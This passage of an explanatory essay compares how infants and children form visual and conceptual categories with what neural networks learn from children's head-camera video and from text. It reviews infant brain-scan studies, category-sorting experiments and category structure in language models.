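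The category result has some limits. The data from any one baby are very noisy, and a reliable pattern emerged only when the researchers averaged over pairs of babies. They also chose the 36 pictures from a larger set because these produced strong and easily separated responses in adults. The researchers allowed for four visual properties, but others could still have contributed to the result. Trees, for example, share a leafy texture that none of the four measures captures. Visual similarities like this matter because silhouettes partly matched adult brains in the 2014 comparison.

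O'Doherty's team partly addressed the last problem by comparing the babies with three versions of AlexNet: one untrained, one trained with labels and one trained contrastively without them. Both trained networks matched the babies better than the untrained one did, and their deep layers matched the late ventral areas best. The babies' representations therefore contain fairly complex visual features, whether or not "category" is the right word for them. The network trained without labels matched the babies about as well as the one trained with them, and some of its layers matched the babies better than they matched the adults.

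The match shows that features of this kind can be learned from pictures, but not that the babies learned them as the network did, because evolution might have produced the same ones. O’Doherty and colleagues give the example of retinal cells whose layout is well suited to detecting edges, which they regard as an adaptation to the statistics of the visual world. They suggest that a similar adaptation may extend to categories, since two months of blurred and nearly colourless vision seems little to learn from. Still, a baby awake for six hours a day will have had more than 400 hours of vision by the average age of the younger group. The researchers leave the question open and think that some inborn responsiveness probably works together with learning.

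The team's data may eventually help to decide whether the categories come from experience. The team counted ages from the due date, and 29 of the 130 younger babies were born early. These babies had been looking at the world for longer than full-term babies of the same age by this count, so they should be ahead if the categories come from experience. So far the team has confirmed that its results hold when the babies born early are excluded, but it has not compared the two groups.

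### Training on a child's own video

Researchers can test the other half of the claim by training a network on what a child sees. The SAYCam collection provides 472 hours of video from head cameras that three children wore between the ages of 6 and 31 months, usually for an hour or two a week. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) reported the first success in learning high-level visual representations from such recordings with general-purpose methods.

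Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, extended this by training separate networks on each child's video. They used DINO, masked autoencoders and a third method, with architectures that have no components designed specifically for objects, people or places. They then trained readouts for nine tasks, such as naming objects, recognising places and marking which pixels belong to which object, and reported each score as a percentage of that achieved by a DINO network trained on all of ImageNet.

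The DINO network trained on one child's 194 hours of video, or about 16 days of waking life at 12 hours a day, averaged about 70% across the tasks. A network trained on a tenth of ImageNet did about as well, while an untrained network averaged 19%. Training on the other two children's videos gave 67% and 65%, so the result does not depend on one child's footage. When Orhan and Lake plotted the average representation of each ImageNet category, dog categories tended to lie near each other, and birds, vehicles and clothing also formed clusters.

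The networks also had weaknesses that a two-year-old does not have. They were more sensitive to the background than networks trained on ImageNet, and their maps of an object's location often extended onto neighbouring objects. Orhan and Lake suspect that a network needs to see objects against many different backgrounds before it can separate object from background, and a few rooms in one house do not provide that variety. They also trained a network to fill in the bottom half of a picture from the top half. It usually continued an object's colour, texture and rough outline, but it could not produce plausible legs for a dog.

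These results show that a child's view contains a good deal of visual structure and that a fairly general learner can extract some of it, but they don't show that the child's view is especially good for learning. A network trained on 200 hours of video from cameras worn by adults averaged 66%, about the same as networks trained on video from two of the children, and one trained on short YouTube clips averaged 75%. DINO also relies on cropping and colour distortion that engineers chose for photographs, and the readouts used to name things were trained on labels.

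### Adding what the child hears

Children hear people talk about what they see, which gives them information that silent video lacks. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of recordings from one SAYCam child, about 1% of the child's waking life over the period. They paired 600,000 video frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances. Their network learned contrastively, as SimCLR does, but it pulled together the representations of a frame and the words spoken at that moment. If people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the word's representation should end up near the object's.

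The researchers tested the network as psychologists test toddlers, by giving it a word and four pictures to choose from. On frames from the same child's video, it chose correctly 61.6% of the time across 22 words, compared with 25% for guessing. When they shuffled the utterances so that words no longer coincided with what was in view, the score dropped to 26.7%. With a random, untrained visual part, it scored 38.0%. The network's accuracy therefore depended on both the timing of the words and a trained visual representation. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures, scored 66.7% on the same test.

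But on new photographs of single objects against a white background, the child-trained network scored only 34.7%, while CLIP scored 99.4%. The network did better than chance on 58 of 64 words but was right more than half the time on only 16. Some of what it learned about "bucket" must have been specific to the buckets and rooms in the video. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) repeats the experiment for all three SAYCam children and finds that a network can learn words from each child's video, even though speech matches what is in view more often for some children than for others.

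Frank and colleagues then asked whether more video would solve the problem, using 2,441 hours from 48 English-learning children in the BabyView collection. They also separated learning to see from learning words by freezing the visual part of the network and training only the link to language. Some of their visual networks had learned from the children's video, while others were DINOv3 networks trained on selected internet images.

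With the best internet-trained network, the system picked the right picture for 81.6% of 60 common objects. With vision learned from the children's video, it did better than chance but far worse than with the internet-trained network at every amount of data. The test used stock photographs, which might have favoured the internet-trained networks, so Frank and colleagues built another test from the children's own recordings. The internet-trained networks still did better. Yet all the visual networks could sort the stock photographs almost perfectly when given examples of each category. The poorer ones could tell the objects apart in clean pictures but could not use those distinctions to work out what a word meant in a cluttered scene.

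Frank and colleagues conclude that a learner can learn words from coincidences, but only if it already has a strong visual representation. Children evidently have one by the time they start to talk. As Lao would point out, the networks got theirs from pictures that people had selected, not from the video a child supplied.

Most of the speech was also of little use for this kind of learning. Only about 10% of the utterances were rated automatically as referring to something visible in the frame, or perhaps 16% after a check against human ratings. A system trained only on these utterances scored 88.8%, better than one trained on all of them. A child may be able to spot such moments in ways that a network trained on frames and transcripts can't, such as by following a parent's gaze.

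The children and the networks also learned at different paces. At one year old, children recognise few of the test words, although they have already had more hours of experience than the networks. Their knowledge then grows quickly during the second year, while the networks' scores rise gradually with more data. The comparison is rough because the children's vocabularies come from parents' reports and the networks' from picture tests, and because the networks saw their data repeatedly and in random order. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) removes the last difference by training on the video as one chronological stream, and its network still learned to connect some words with things. But a network that keeps a single tally of words and sights does not explain why children start so late and then learn so fast.

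One possible remedy is to give the network more built-in structure. *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate program to divide each frame into candidate objects and track them for a few moments around an utterance. The network then matches words to tracked objects instead of whole scenes. This builds in the assumption, which nativists have long attributed to infants, that the world consists of persistent objects and that words tend to name them.

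There is some evidence that training a network on experience like a baby's makes it more like a baby's brain. In *Models trained on infant views are more predictive of infant visual cortex*, a conference abstract by O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2025), Vong's network matched the late ventral areas of two-month-olds better than CLIP did, while CLIP matched adults better. But Vong's network was trained on far less data than CLIP, and a poorly trained network might resemble an immature brain whatever it was trained on. Its training footage also came from a child who was at least six months old, not two months.

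The results differ in older children. In *Vision Models Capture Complementary Representations in Children That Converge in Adults*, Bersch, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026) recorded scalp electrical activity in 16 eight-year-olds, 11 twelve-year-olds and 20 adults. CLIP matched the recordings from age eight, whereas networks trained on pictures alone, including DINO, matched strongly only in adults. The samples are small, and the method differs from the baby scans, so the two studies cannot be combined into one developmental timeline. Together, they still make it unlikely that any single network is the best model of human vision at every age.

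### Learning from what moves

The networks described so far need a readout trained on examples before they can name an object or trace its outline, but babies aren't given thousands of outlined pictures. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, tried to remove the readout training with a network that learns to predict motion and then answers questions by changing its own input.

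The network is trained with a form of masked prediction on pairs of video frames 150 to 450 milliseconds apart. It receives all of the first frame but only about 100 of the second frame's 1,024 patches, chosen at random. It has to predict the rest of the second frame, and the loss is again the average squared error.

Suppose a toddler pushes a red cup across a table. The first frame shows how the cup looks but leaves its next position uncertain. The few scattered patches visible in the second frame are enough to work out how far the cup has moved, though not to reconstruct its appearance. To keep the error low, the network has to get appearance from the first frame and motion from those patches.

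Aw and colleagues use this division to find objects. Their procedure has three steps, which they call perturb, compare and aggregate:

1. Perturb: the program takes a still picture and pretends that one small patch of the cup has moved, say ten pixels to the right. It asks the network to predict the rest of the next frame.
2. Compare: the program measures how far every point has moved between this prediction and the prediction without the change. In training, the parts of a cup nearly always moved together, so points on the cup might shift by nine or ten pixels and points on the table by none or one.
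3. Aggregate: the program keeps every point that shifted by more than some threshold, such as five pixels. These points are the cup.

A similar method tracks a point from one frame to the next by adding a small mark to the first frame and finding where the mark changes the prediction. The program estimates depth by tracking points between the views from a left and a right camera, because near things shift more between the two views than distant ones. The network is not trained on any of these tasks.

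The researchers trained one version on 868 hours of BabyView video from 34 children, about three months of waking life. It correctly identified the further of two points more than 90% of the time. On a set of real videos, it tracked moving points about as well as programs trained with labels, though it did slightly worse than them on artificial videos. It outlined objects about as well as several programs trained on labelled pictures, but less well than SAM2, which was trained on far more human annotation.

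A version trained on 132 hours of video from one child, aged 9 to 30 months, performed similarly on most tasks. So did versions that saw this child's video only once, in the order it was recorded, except that clips were shuffled within periods of up to a day. These results are better than the earlier head-camera networks would suggest, despite the less varied experience, though the tasks also differ.

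Aw and colleagues found that the success depended on both the network's training and the perturb-and-compare procedure used to read out objects. When they trained another network on the same total amount of visible picture, divided equally between the two frames, the procedure worked much worse because motion was no longer concentrated in a few patches that the program could change. The original network outlined objects less well than DINOv3 when they replaced the procedure with a simple search for similar patches.

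The network was nearly perfect on a new test of simple physics, in which a hand pushes, lifts or supports objects. The test was fairly lenient, because the researchers gave the network the hand's final position and counted a prediction as right if it was closer to the true outcome than the starting picture was. V-JEPA2, an existing network trained on much more video, was also almost perfect. The test did not cover whether a heavy object is harder to move, or whether an object continues to exist when hidden. Babies' understanding of hidden objects is among the best-known evidence that nativists cite.

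Aw and colleagues acknowledge two larger limits. People wrote the readouts, so the network did not discover by itself that moving one patch would be a good way to find an object. The system can also find a cup's edges but has no way of grouping it with other cups, so it does not explain how a child learns to do this or to call them "cups". Direct comparisons with children are also scarce. The network learned to judge depth early in training and to outline objects late, but the researchers warn that this order depends partly on the difficulty of each test.

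### What the camera leaves out

A head camera records everything in front of a child in equal detail, but people see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, which they move about three times a second. *Toddlers’ Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning* (Yu, Aubret and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this difference matters for object learning. It used recordings of 38 toddlers and their caregivers, who wore eye trackers while playing with the same 24 toys for about 15 minutes.

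The researchers cut a small square from each frame, centred on where the toddler was looking, and trained networks from scratch to produce similar representations for squares from frames close together in time. This training relies on the fact that an object's identity changes more slowly than its appearance. When a toddler turns a toy duck in her hands, for example, the pixels change constantly, but the toy is still the same duck. The researchers then used a readout to identify the toys from these representations. The table shows its accuracy for different ways of choosing which part of the frame to use.

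| Training pictures from toddlers | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Small square where the toddler looked | 86.3 |
| Small square at the centre of the frame | 83.8 |
| Whole frame | 78.4 |
| Small square at a random position | 73.6 |

Much of the gain over the whole frame came from narrowing the view, and knowing where the eyes were pointing added only 2.5 points. Toddlers presumably turn their heads towards what they are playing with, so the centre of the frame is already a good guess at where they are looking. The test pictures were also squares centred on toys that people had looked at, which gives some advantage to a network trained on similar squares. Still, squares placed at random did considerably worse, so where a child looks affects what a network can learn from the video.

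Toddlers' recordings also produced slightly better representations than their caregivers'. The clearest difference in behaviour was that toddlers looked longer at toys they were holding. Accuracy for the toddlers' recordings was highest when the network treated frames up to a second and a half apart as views of one thing. Longer intervals reduced accuracy for the adults' recordings, probably because the adult had already looked at something else. Yu and colleagues note that these adults were playing with a child and might look around differently on their own.

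This changes how to interpret all the head-camera results. The child has already picked up the cup, turned it over and brought it close, so the video contains useful views that the child's actions produced. A network trained on it may therefore learn more than it could from a camera left on a shelf. But the network cannot move and see what changes, as Helmholtz's learner does. If it confuses a cup with the saucer beneath it, it depends on footage of somebody lifting the cup, while a toddler can lift it herself. Aw's program simulates a patch moving, which is something like trying out an action, but it never checks whether the real cup would have moved that way.

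Camera footage is also sharper and more colourful than what newborns see. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) imitated newborn vision by starting their networks on grey, blurred pictures and gradually adding colour and detail. They also trained the networks to represent neighbouring video frames similarly. Networks that spent the first 30% of training this way, and the rest on ordinary self-supervised training, recognised objects and judged depth better than networks that had ordinary training throughout.

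Early blur may push a network to rely on overall shape, since fine texture is not available at first. Cai and colleagues cite evidence that people who miss this blurred period have lasting trouble with faces, which would fit this explanation. But some of the networks' robustness may come from practice with blur, which is likely to help on the family of tests that used blurred pictures. The researchers also chose the 30% by trying different values and keeping the one that performed best, so the timing is not evidence about why infant vision develops at the rate it does.

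### How much has to be built in

Nativists hold that babies begin with some knowledge of objects, space and other people, partly because they show it so early and partly because their experience seems too messy to have taught it. Empiricists reply that experience is richer than it looks. Both can find support in the results from networks trained on children's video. Orhan and Lake's networks learned broad groupings from a few weeks of one child's video with no built-in notion of an object, which weakens the argument from messy input. But they did not separate objects cleanly from their backgrounds, and Frank's much larger collection of video did not give networks the visual representations that early word learning seems to need. Empiricists can attribute these failures to too little video or to the lack of touch and movement, while nativists can attribute them to the lack of the right starting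 assumptions.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as innate. Aw and colleagues distinguish inborn machinery, such as an architecture or a way of learning, from inborn content, such as a concept of an object. They place their own system between the two. Its general design and readouts are fixed in advance, and they suggest evolution could have supplied the equivalent in compact brain circuits. It learned how things look and move entirely from video. They think this counts against strong versions of nativism that require a lot of inborn content.

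A nativist could dispute this, because the readout finds the cup by treating whatever moves together as one thing, which is close to the principle about objects that nativists say babies are born with. The rule is short and doesn't describe what a cup looks like, but the trained network outlined objects much less well without it. The experiment is good evidence that a learner with this rule can get the rest from a child's experience. It doesn't show whether babies also have to learn the rule, because the network was given it.

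## How people form categories, with and without names

Aw and colleagues' network can outline a cup but can't group it with other cups. Other networks seem to come closer, since their representations of cup pictures often lie near one another. But these are only clusters based on resemblance, and people's categories can cut across appearance. A gardener, for example, pulls up a dandelion with the other weeds but leaves the marigold it resembles. Whether networks and people form the same categories therefore depends on how much people rely on resemblance when nobody tells them what belongs together.

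Philosophers long assumed that definitions determine what belongs to a category. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces this view to Plato and Aristotle, for whom a thing either belonged to a kind or did not. Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that everyday categories such as games have no defining conditions. Their members share a family resemblance, much as relatives may share various features without any one feature being common to them all.

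In 1975 the psychologists Rosch and Mervis made this idea measurable by asking people to list the attributes of various birds, fruits, tools and so on. The members that people had rated as most typical shared more attributes with the rest of their category and fewer with other categories. On this account, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin because it shares more attributes with other birds. Familiarity matters less than one might expect. According to *Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, a person may see rugs and tables every day and still find the table a much better example of furniture.

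If everyday categories have this structure, people should produce it when they make up their own categories. A clustering program would produce it too, which would give the third claim some initial support.

### Sorting ten animals

Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson (1987), in *Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction*, expected this. They drew ten cartoon animals that differed in head shape, number of legs, body markings and tail length. Each feature had two values, written here as 1 and 0. One animal was 1111, another was its opposite, 0000, and each of the other eight differed from one of these two in a single feature. The researchers asked students to divide the animals into two groups of five in whatever way seemed natural.

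| Way of sorting | One group | Other group | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall resemblance | 1111, 1110, 1101, 1011, 0111 | 0000, 0001, 0010, 0100, 1000 | 6.4 |
| First feature only | 1111, 1110, 1101, 1011, 1000 | 0000, 0001, 0010, 0100, 0111 | 7.2 |

The last column measures how far the animals are from their group's average. In the first group of the resemblance sort, four of the five animals have a 1 on any given feature, so the average is 0.8. Four animals differ from it by 0.2 and one differs by 0.8. The squares of these differences add up to 0.8 per feature, which makes 3.2 for the four features and 6.4 for both groups. In the one-feature sort, all the animals in a group agree on the first feature, so it adds nothing. They split three to two on each of the other three features, which adds 1.2 per feature. That makes 3.6 for each group and 7.2 in all.

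The clustering program k-means reduces this total by assigning each item to the group with the nearest average, recalculating the averages, and repeating until no item changes groups. The resemblance sort is better by this standard. The two sorts differ only in where they put 1000 and 0111, so a student could have turned one into the other by moving just two animals. But every student in the first experiment sorted by a single feature.

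Medin and colleagues tried several ways to change this. They raised the number of features to six, which increases the advantage of sorting by resemblance, but 19 of 20 students still used one feature. Asking students to use all the features had no effect. They told another 50 students that the animals came from two genetically related groups and asked them to think about how each feature might help an animal survive. For some of these students, they also pointed out 1111 and 0000 as the best-adapted animals of each group. Of the 50, 49 sorted by a single feature.

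The researchers then gave each feature three values, so that no single feature could split the twelve animals evenly. Fourteen of 41 students still sorted by a single feature. Some looked for tiny differences among the medium-length tails and counted half of them as long. One sorted by how far each drawing was from the top of its card. Eight students produced the resemblance sort, but only one of them described a method that involved overall resemblance.

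People may still be sorting by resemblance, because the calculation counts all four features equally and people may not. If differences in head shape count 1.5 times as much as the others, the total for the resemblance sort rises to 7.2, the same as for a sort by head shape, and with any higher weight the sort by head shape is better. Medin and colleagues did not check that their features were equally noticeable, and in one version 12 of 16 students chose the number of legs, so some features probably stood out. But noticeability can't explain the student who measured from the top of the card. Medin and colleagues also cite earlier work by Imai and Garner, who measured how noticeable each difference was and still found that people did not group by overall similarity, though they used fewer features.

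More likely, the students looked for a rule and gave weight to whatever supplied one. Ahn and Medin (1989), in *A Two-stage Categorization Model of Family Resemblance Sorting*, propose that people begin by looking for a defining feature and form their first groups around it. This fits the results for the three-valued animals, where many students sorted eight by one feature and then found some way to place the other four. Watanabe's theorem says that a learner must give some properties more weight than others. These students seem to have chosen the weights after seeing the animals, whereas k-means uses the weights it is given.

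### When people do go by resemblance

*Constructing concepts without feedback* (Doan and Vigo, 2025) reviews exceptions to this result. One concerns the instructions, since asking for two groups may encourage people to look for a single contrast between them. When Pothos and Close let people make as many groups as they liked, some sorted by one feature and some by two, depending on the items.

Another exception depends on what people can see while they sort. Regehr and Brooks showed people a standard example of each of two categories and had them place the remaining cards one at a time beneath one or the other. When the cards stayed face up, people sorted by one feature. When the cards lay face down, so that people couldn't compare a new card with earlier ones, most sorted by overall resemblance. People may favor a rule such as "long tails on the left" partly because it makes their sorting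 easy to check and tidy up when they can see all the cards.

Medin and colleagues cite Kemler-Nelson (1984), who found that five-year-olds, but not ten-year-olds, had more trouble learning a category defined by one feature than one defined by overall similarity. Adults whom she encouraged not to analyse the items also tended to rely on overall similarity. A clustering program may therefore be a better model of a young child, or of an adult who isn't thinking hard about the task, than of a student asked to make sense of ten cards laid out on a desk.

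Psychologists have built models of how people sort things on the same principle as clustering programs. In Pothos and Chater's simplicity model, people look for groups whose members are as alike as possible and as different as possible from members of other groups. The model uses information theory to score how intuitive each possible grouping is. In Pothos and Close's experiments, people tended to sort by one feature or by two, depending on which sort the model scored as more intuitive. The comparison between clustering and human sorting holds fairly well here, because a formula based on similarity predicted much of what people did when they had no labels, feedback or fixed number of groups.

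Other models, including John Anderson's rational model and SUSTAIN, process items one at a time, which is closer to how people encounter things outside a laboratory. This also makes the models harder to apply to tasks in which people see a whole set at once or have only one category to think about.

### Completing a set without feedback

Doan and Vigo tested whether people could use several features at once without anyone correcting them. Students saw three clocks, one after another, and then chose which of five others should come next. The clocks were round or square, had white or black hands, and had few or many marks around the edge. The researchers told students that every trial had a right answer and that accuracy would earn them money, but never told them whether they were right. Each student did 48 trials with clocks and 48 with T-shirts, in either order.

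One group of 48 students always saw sets such as a round clock with white hands and few marks, a square clock with black hands and many marks, and a round clock with white hands and many marks. Adding a square clock with black hands and few marks completes this set, which then contains every clock that is either round with white hands or square with black hands. Students chose the completing item 66% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. They improved during the first task and kept the improvement when the pictures changed, choosing the completing item 63% of the time in the first task and 70% in the second.

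The other 46 students had a harder pattern, in which all three features matter. A typical set was a beige V-neck shirt with three lines, a beige round-neck shirt with one line, and a white round-neck shirt with three lines. The shirt most like all three is beige, with a round neck and three lines, since it matches each of them on two features. Students chose this sort of item only 4% of the time. They chose the equivalent of a white V-neck shirt with one line 58% of the time, although it matches each of the three shirts on only one feature.

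The simplicity model fails badly on these results because it rates both favoured completions as the least intuitive ones available. Doan and Vigo note in its defence that it was meant for items people see together. They prefer Vigo's theory that people choose whatever makes the finished set seem least complex. This theory ranks the students' favourite first in both patterns. For the harder pattern, though, it scores the favourite only slightly differently from three other items (−0.25 versus −0.30), while 58% of students chose the favourite and at most 16% chose any other item.

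A reviewer suggested to Doan and Vigo a simpler explanation, that students chose the value of each feature that had come up only once. Two of the shirts are beige and one is white, so they would choose white. Only one has a V-neck and only one has a single line, so they would choose those too. This "minority rule" gives the favoured answer for both patterns and applies to each feature separately. Doan and Vigo reply that the rule predicts no difference between the patterns, yet students did better on the easier one, and that only about 6% of students described anything like it. But the difference was no longer significant in the second task. The harder pattern also had only eight different sets of three, so students could have memorised some of the answers.

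The minority rule seems quite likely to explain much of the result. Students had to say which item came next in a series, and they could sensibly do this by evening out the colours and necklines, without any notion of a kind of shirt. The experiment is better evidence against similarity-based clustering, since even with very simple items and nobody to correct them, students did not pick the item that such a cluster would absorb first.

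### Reasons why things belong together

In their fifth experiment, Medin and colleagues drew students away from sorting by single features by using symptoms with an obvious connection. They described eight imaginary patients by five symptoms each. Within each of two pairs, the symptoms always occurred together. One pair, such as dizziness and earache, had an obvious connection, while the other, such as a sore throat and a skin rash, did not. The pairs were statistically identical, so a program given only data on which symptoms occur together would have no basis for choosing between them. Of 38 students, 21 sorted by the pair with the obvious connection, 7 by the other pair and 4 by a single symptom. Some explained that an ear infection could cause both earache and dizziness.

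The same symptoms appeared in connected pairs for some students and unconnected pairs for others, so the result is not due to a few striking words. It also held for imaginary animals, which 16 of 24 students sorted by connected features, such as bright colours and being poisonous, and 5 sorted by unconnected ones. This is the clearest evidence in the study that people sort using knowledge that the items don't contain. A learner following Barlow's redundancy principle would notice both pairs, but couldn't use it to work out that one has a cause behind it and the other looks like a coincidence.

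Medin and colleagues connect this with Murphy and Medin's 1985 proposal that a category holds together to the extent that it fits people's theories about the world. Birds, for example, have hollow bones, wings, feathers and nests in trees. Most of these attributes relate to flying, and someone who knows this has a reason to expect them together. Birds may therefore resemble one another because of what makes them birds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts* contrasts this view with the older idea that people learn prototypes by simple statistical association. In that older view, concepts adjust passively to new examples, and people do little to revise them.

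"Theory" is a grand and vague word for what most people know about ears or birds. If any background knowledge counts, the proposal can explain almost any way of sorting after the fact. It still has to explain why the earlier remarks about genetics and survival made no difference. They probably gave students no particular reason to connect stripes with a long tail. In another experiment, Medin and colleagues drew new animals with features such as webbed feet, feathers and beaks, and mentioned that half of them could fly. Nine of 24 students sorted by overall resemblance, and several said they had picked the best flier and compared the others with it. Fourteen still used one feature, but usually gave a reason connected with flying, such as that a large animal would need more food to fly. The researchers report no group that sorted the same drawings without the hint, so the drawings themselves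 may account for some of the change.

Knowledge can also override resemblance. Medin and colleagues describe a study in which Keil and Batterman (1984) told children about two places. One had palm trees, warm weather and girls with flowers in their hair, but didn't meet the definition of an island. The other had none of these features but was surrounded by water. Kindergartners preferred the first as an island, while nine- and ten-year-olds preferred the second. The younger children were matching the place to a typical picture of an island, as a network trained on holiday photographs might. The older children had learned that an island has to be surrounded by water.

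People's goals also affect which features they use to form categories. A flat stone, a shoe and a heavy torch have little in common, but someone who needs to drive in a nail without a hammer could group them as substitutes. Wattenmaker and colleagues, whom Medin and colleagues also cite, asked people to learn categories of objects whose typical attributes, such as having a flat surface and being easy to grasp, would be useful in a substitute for a hammer. When the researchers mentioned hammers, people more easily learned categories that depended on adding up these attributes. With the same objects but no hint, such categories were no easier to learn than others.

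Like the dolphin, the shoe belongs with different things for different purposes, and someone getting dressed would group it with socks. A readout with adjustable weights could reproduce either grouping from one representation if the representation contained the right features, but someone would have to specify which grouping to use for each purpose.

### What a name adds

A name can supply the reason for a grouping, or at least suggest that there is one. Medin and colleagues tested this by asking students to sort descriptions of ten women into two groups. In one version, the traits all concerned how outgoing a person is, such as energetic, bold or inhibited, while in another they came from unrelated aspects of personality. The researchers sometimes told students what the two groups were, and sometimes used different words for the same trait in different women, as real descriptions would.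 The table shows how many students sorted by overall resemblance.

| Traits | Names given | Same words repeated | Varied words |
|---|---|---|---|
| How outgoing the women are | None | 3 of 12 | 10 of 14 |
| How outgoing the women are | Extroverts and introverts | 8 of 13 | |
| Unrelated | None | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Unrelated | Spies and truck-stop waitresses | 4 of 19 | 0 of 9 |

Naming the extroverts and introverts raised the number from 3 of 12 to 8 of 13. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance. The names "spies" and "waitresses" had very little effect, perhaps because students had no firm idea of what a waitress was like, or had a different idea from the researchers. So a name seems to help much more when it brings to mind something people already know than when it only labels a group.

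The largest number in the table, 10 of 14, came from students who had no names. Students in these groups had formed the idea of extroverts and introverts, though few used those terms. One described the categories as women who would be fun to be with and women you wouldn't take to a party. People can therefore form this kind of category without a word for it, just as the brain activity of two-month-olds shows groupings of cats and trees long before they know the names. But the students were adults reading descriptions in English, and they had learned about outgoing people partly from what others say about them.

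Names also help people communicate, which sorting experiments leave out. *Concepts and Categorization*, a review, notes that people use concepts to communicate as well as to categorise, and warns that studying either use alone can mislead. A gardener sorting plants for herself can decide what counts as a weed however she likes, but if she wants a neighbour to help with the weeding, they have to roughly agree. A child learning a word faces a similar problem. Medin and colleagues mention that children often extend a word on the basis of one striking property, for example by calling every round thing "moon". Hearing how other people use the word then gives the child a reason to revise the category, even if nobody sets out to teach it. A network trained only on pictures gets no such feedback.

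### Categories inside language models

Language models do get it second-hand, from the people who wrote their training text. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 of these models with ratings psychologists collected in the 1970s. The ratings cover 1,049 items in 34 categories and include how typical each item is of its category. For example, an orange is a very typical fruit, but a squash is not.

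The researchers used k-means to divide each model's word representations into as many groups as people had used. They scored the match from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT, an older and fairly small model, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. The models' clusters therefore match human categories to a considerable extent, though the researchers chose the best layer and set the number of groups.

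The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's representation is to that of its category, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the results with people's ratings of how typical the item is. BERT's correlation was 0.38. Most of the models designed to generate text, which include all the large ones in the study, scored below 0.15. These figures come from the first layer, where a word's representation doesn't depend on context. The layers that best separated categories did even worse. Shani and colleagues conclude that the models capture the boundaries of human categories but not their internal structure.

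That may be right, but the test is rather indirect. The closeness of "robin" to "bird" depends on how people use the two words in text, and writers have little reason to mention that a robin is a bird. Rosch and Mervis found that typical members of a category share attributes with the other members, so a test closer to theirs would measure how near "robin" is to "sparrow", "eagle" and other birds. The study also looked only at distances inside the models. A model might answer questions about typical birds sensibly, using information that these distances do not reflect. Shani and colleagues could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because they needed access to the representations.

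Their most striking conclusion is that language models compress information more aggressively than people, who keep "inefficient" categories because these are more useful for flexible thinking. They base it on this score, where lower is better:

L = complexity + spread

Complexity is the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item it is. Spread is the average squared distance between the items and the centre of their group. With the ten cartoon animals, knowing which of two equal groups an animal belongs to halves the possibilities, so complexity is 1 bit for both ways of sorting. The spread is 6.4/10, or 0.64, for the resemblance sort and 7.2/10, or 0.72, for the one-feature sort. L is therefore 1.64 for the resemblance sort and 1.72 for the one-feature sort, so the student who sorted by head shape looks less efficient than k-means.

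Shani and colleagues compared human categories with k-means clusters and measured the spread of both inside the language model's own representation. K-means looks for the groups with the smallest spread, so it was almost bound to get a lower, and therefore better, score than categories made by people who never saw that representation. If the researchers had measured spread in a representation built from human similarity judgements, the language model's groups might well have looked like the inefficient ones. The lower k-means scores for every model are therefore weak evidence that models and people optimize for different things.

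Word2Vec and GloVe, two much simpler programs from before the era of chatbots, matched people's broad categories about as well as many of the large models, though they learn only from which words tend to occur near each other. Those word patterns must therefore be enough to group chairs with tables. Shani and colleagues also followed OLMo-7B through its training. The model's match with human categories rose from almost nothing to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps, so the categories came from the text, where people had already put them, as with the herons and storks, and not from the model's design.

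The same problem arises in vision with networks that learn from captioned pictures. CLIP matches people's similarity judgements object by object better than networks trained on unlabelled pictures alone, and its captions are an obvious reason. Bersch and colleagues recorded brain activity in children and adults and compared it with CLIP and with a SimCLR network that had the same design and the same 15 million training pictures but no captions. CLIP accounted for part of the children's brain activity that SimCLR did not. Much of CLIP's overall match came from the division of pictures into faces, toys, scenes and body parts, and into animate and inanimate things. These divisions were about twice as strong in the adults' recordings as in the children's.

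This fits the idea that names gradually reshape what people see, but eight-year-olds and adults differ in much besides vocabulary, and the two networks differ in their training task as well as in whether they were trained with captions. Bersch and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of language. They cite Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), who combined evidence from networks and from people with brain lesions and concluded that language modulates human vision. Lesions help because they can separate language from vision within a person, which comparing two networks cannot do.

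Text contains explanations as well as names. A language model's training data includes statements that ear infections cause dizziness and that poisonous animals often have bright colours. The model might therefore sort the imaginary patients by the connected symptoms, as most of the students did, whereas k-means would have to choose at random. A network trained only on photographs would have to work out which regularities have a common cause, and patients with earache would look much like everybody else in photographs.

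## From seeing to telling a story

The woman at the kitchen window understood the fox, the hens and the open coop as parts of one story. Telling a story here means linking what one sees through time, cause and purpose. Researchers can at least check whether a network makes the same links, so storytelling is a good place to start testing the claim that a network's categories mean to it what they mean to people.

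Predicting the next frame of a video is a different task from telling its story. If the video shows a fox going after hens, a network that predicts less than half a second ahead, as Aw and colleagues' does, can do well by continuing the fox's present movement, without representing what the fox is after. Someone who knows the story can also say why the fox ignored the cat's bowl, and what would have happened if the coop had been shut. The two tasks overlap more over longer periods, since knowing what the fox wants helps predict where it will be in a minute. Training on prediction might therefore lead a network to represent goals and causes.

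### Moving shapes

People see purpose in almost anything that moves the right way. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a silent film, about two and a half minutes long, in which two triangles and a circle move in and around a rectangle. *Agent tracking*, a later paper on how people identify agents, recounts that Heider and Simmel asked 34 viewers to "write down what happened in the picture". All but one described the shapes as living beings or as people with thoughts and feelings, though nobody had suggested this and the viewers presumably knew that shapes have no desires.

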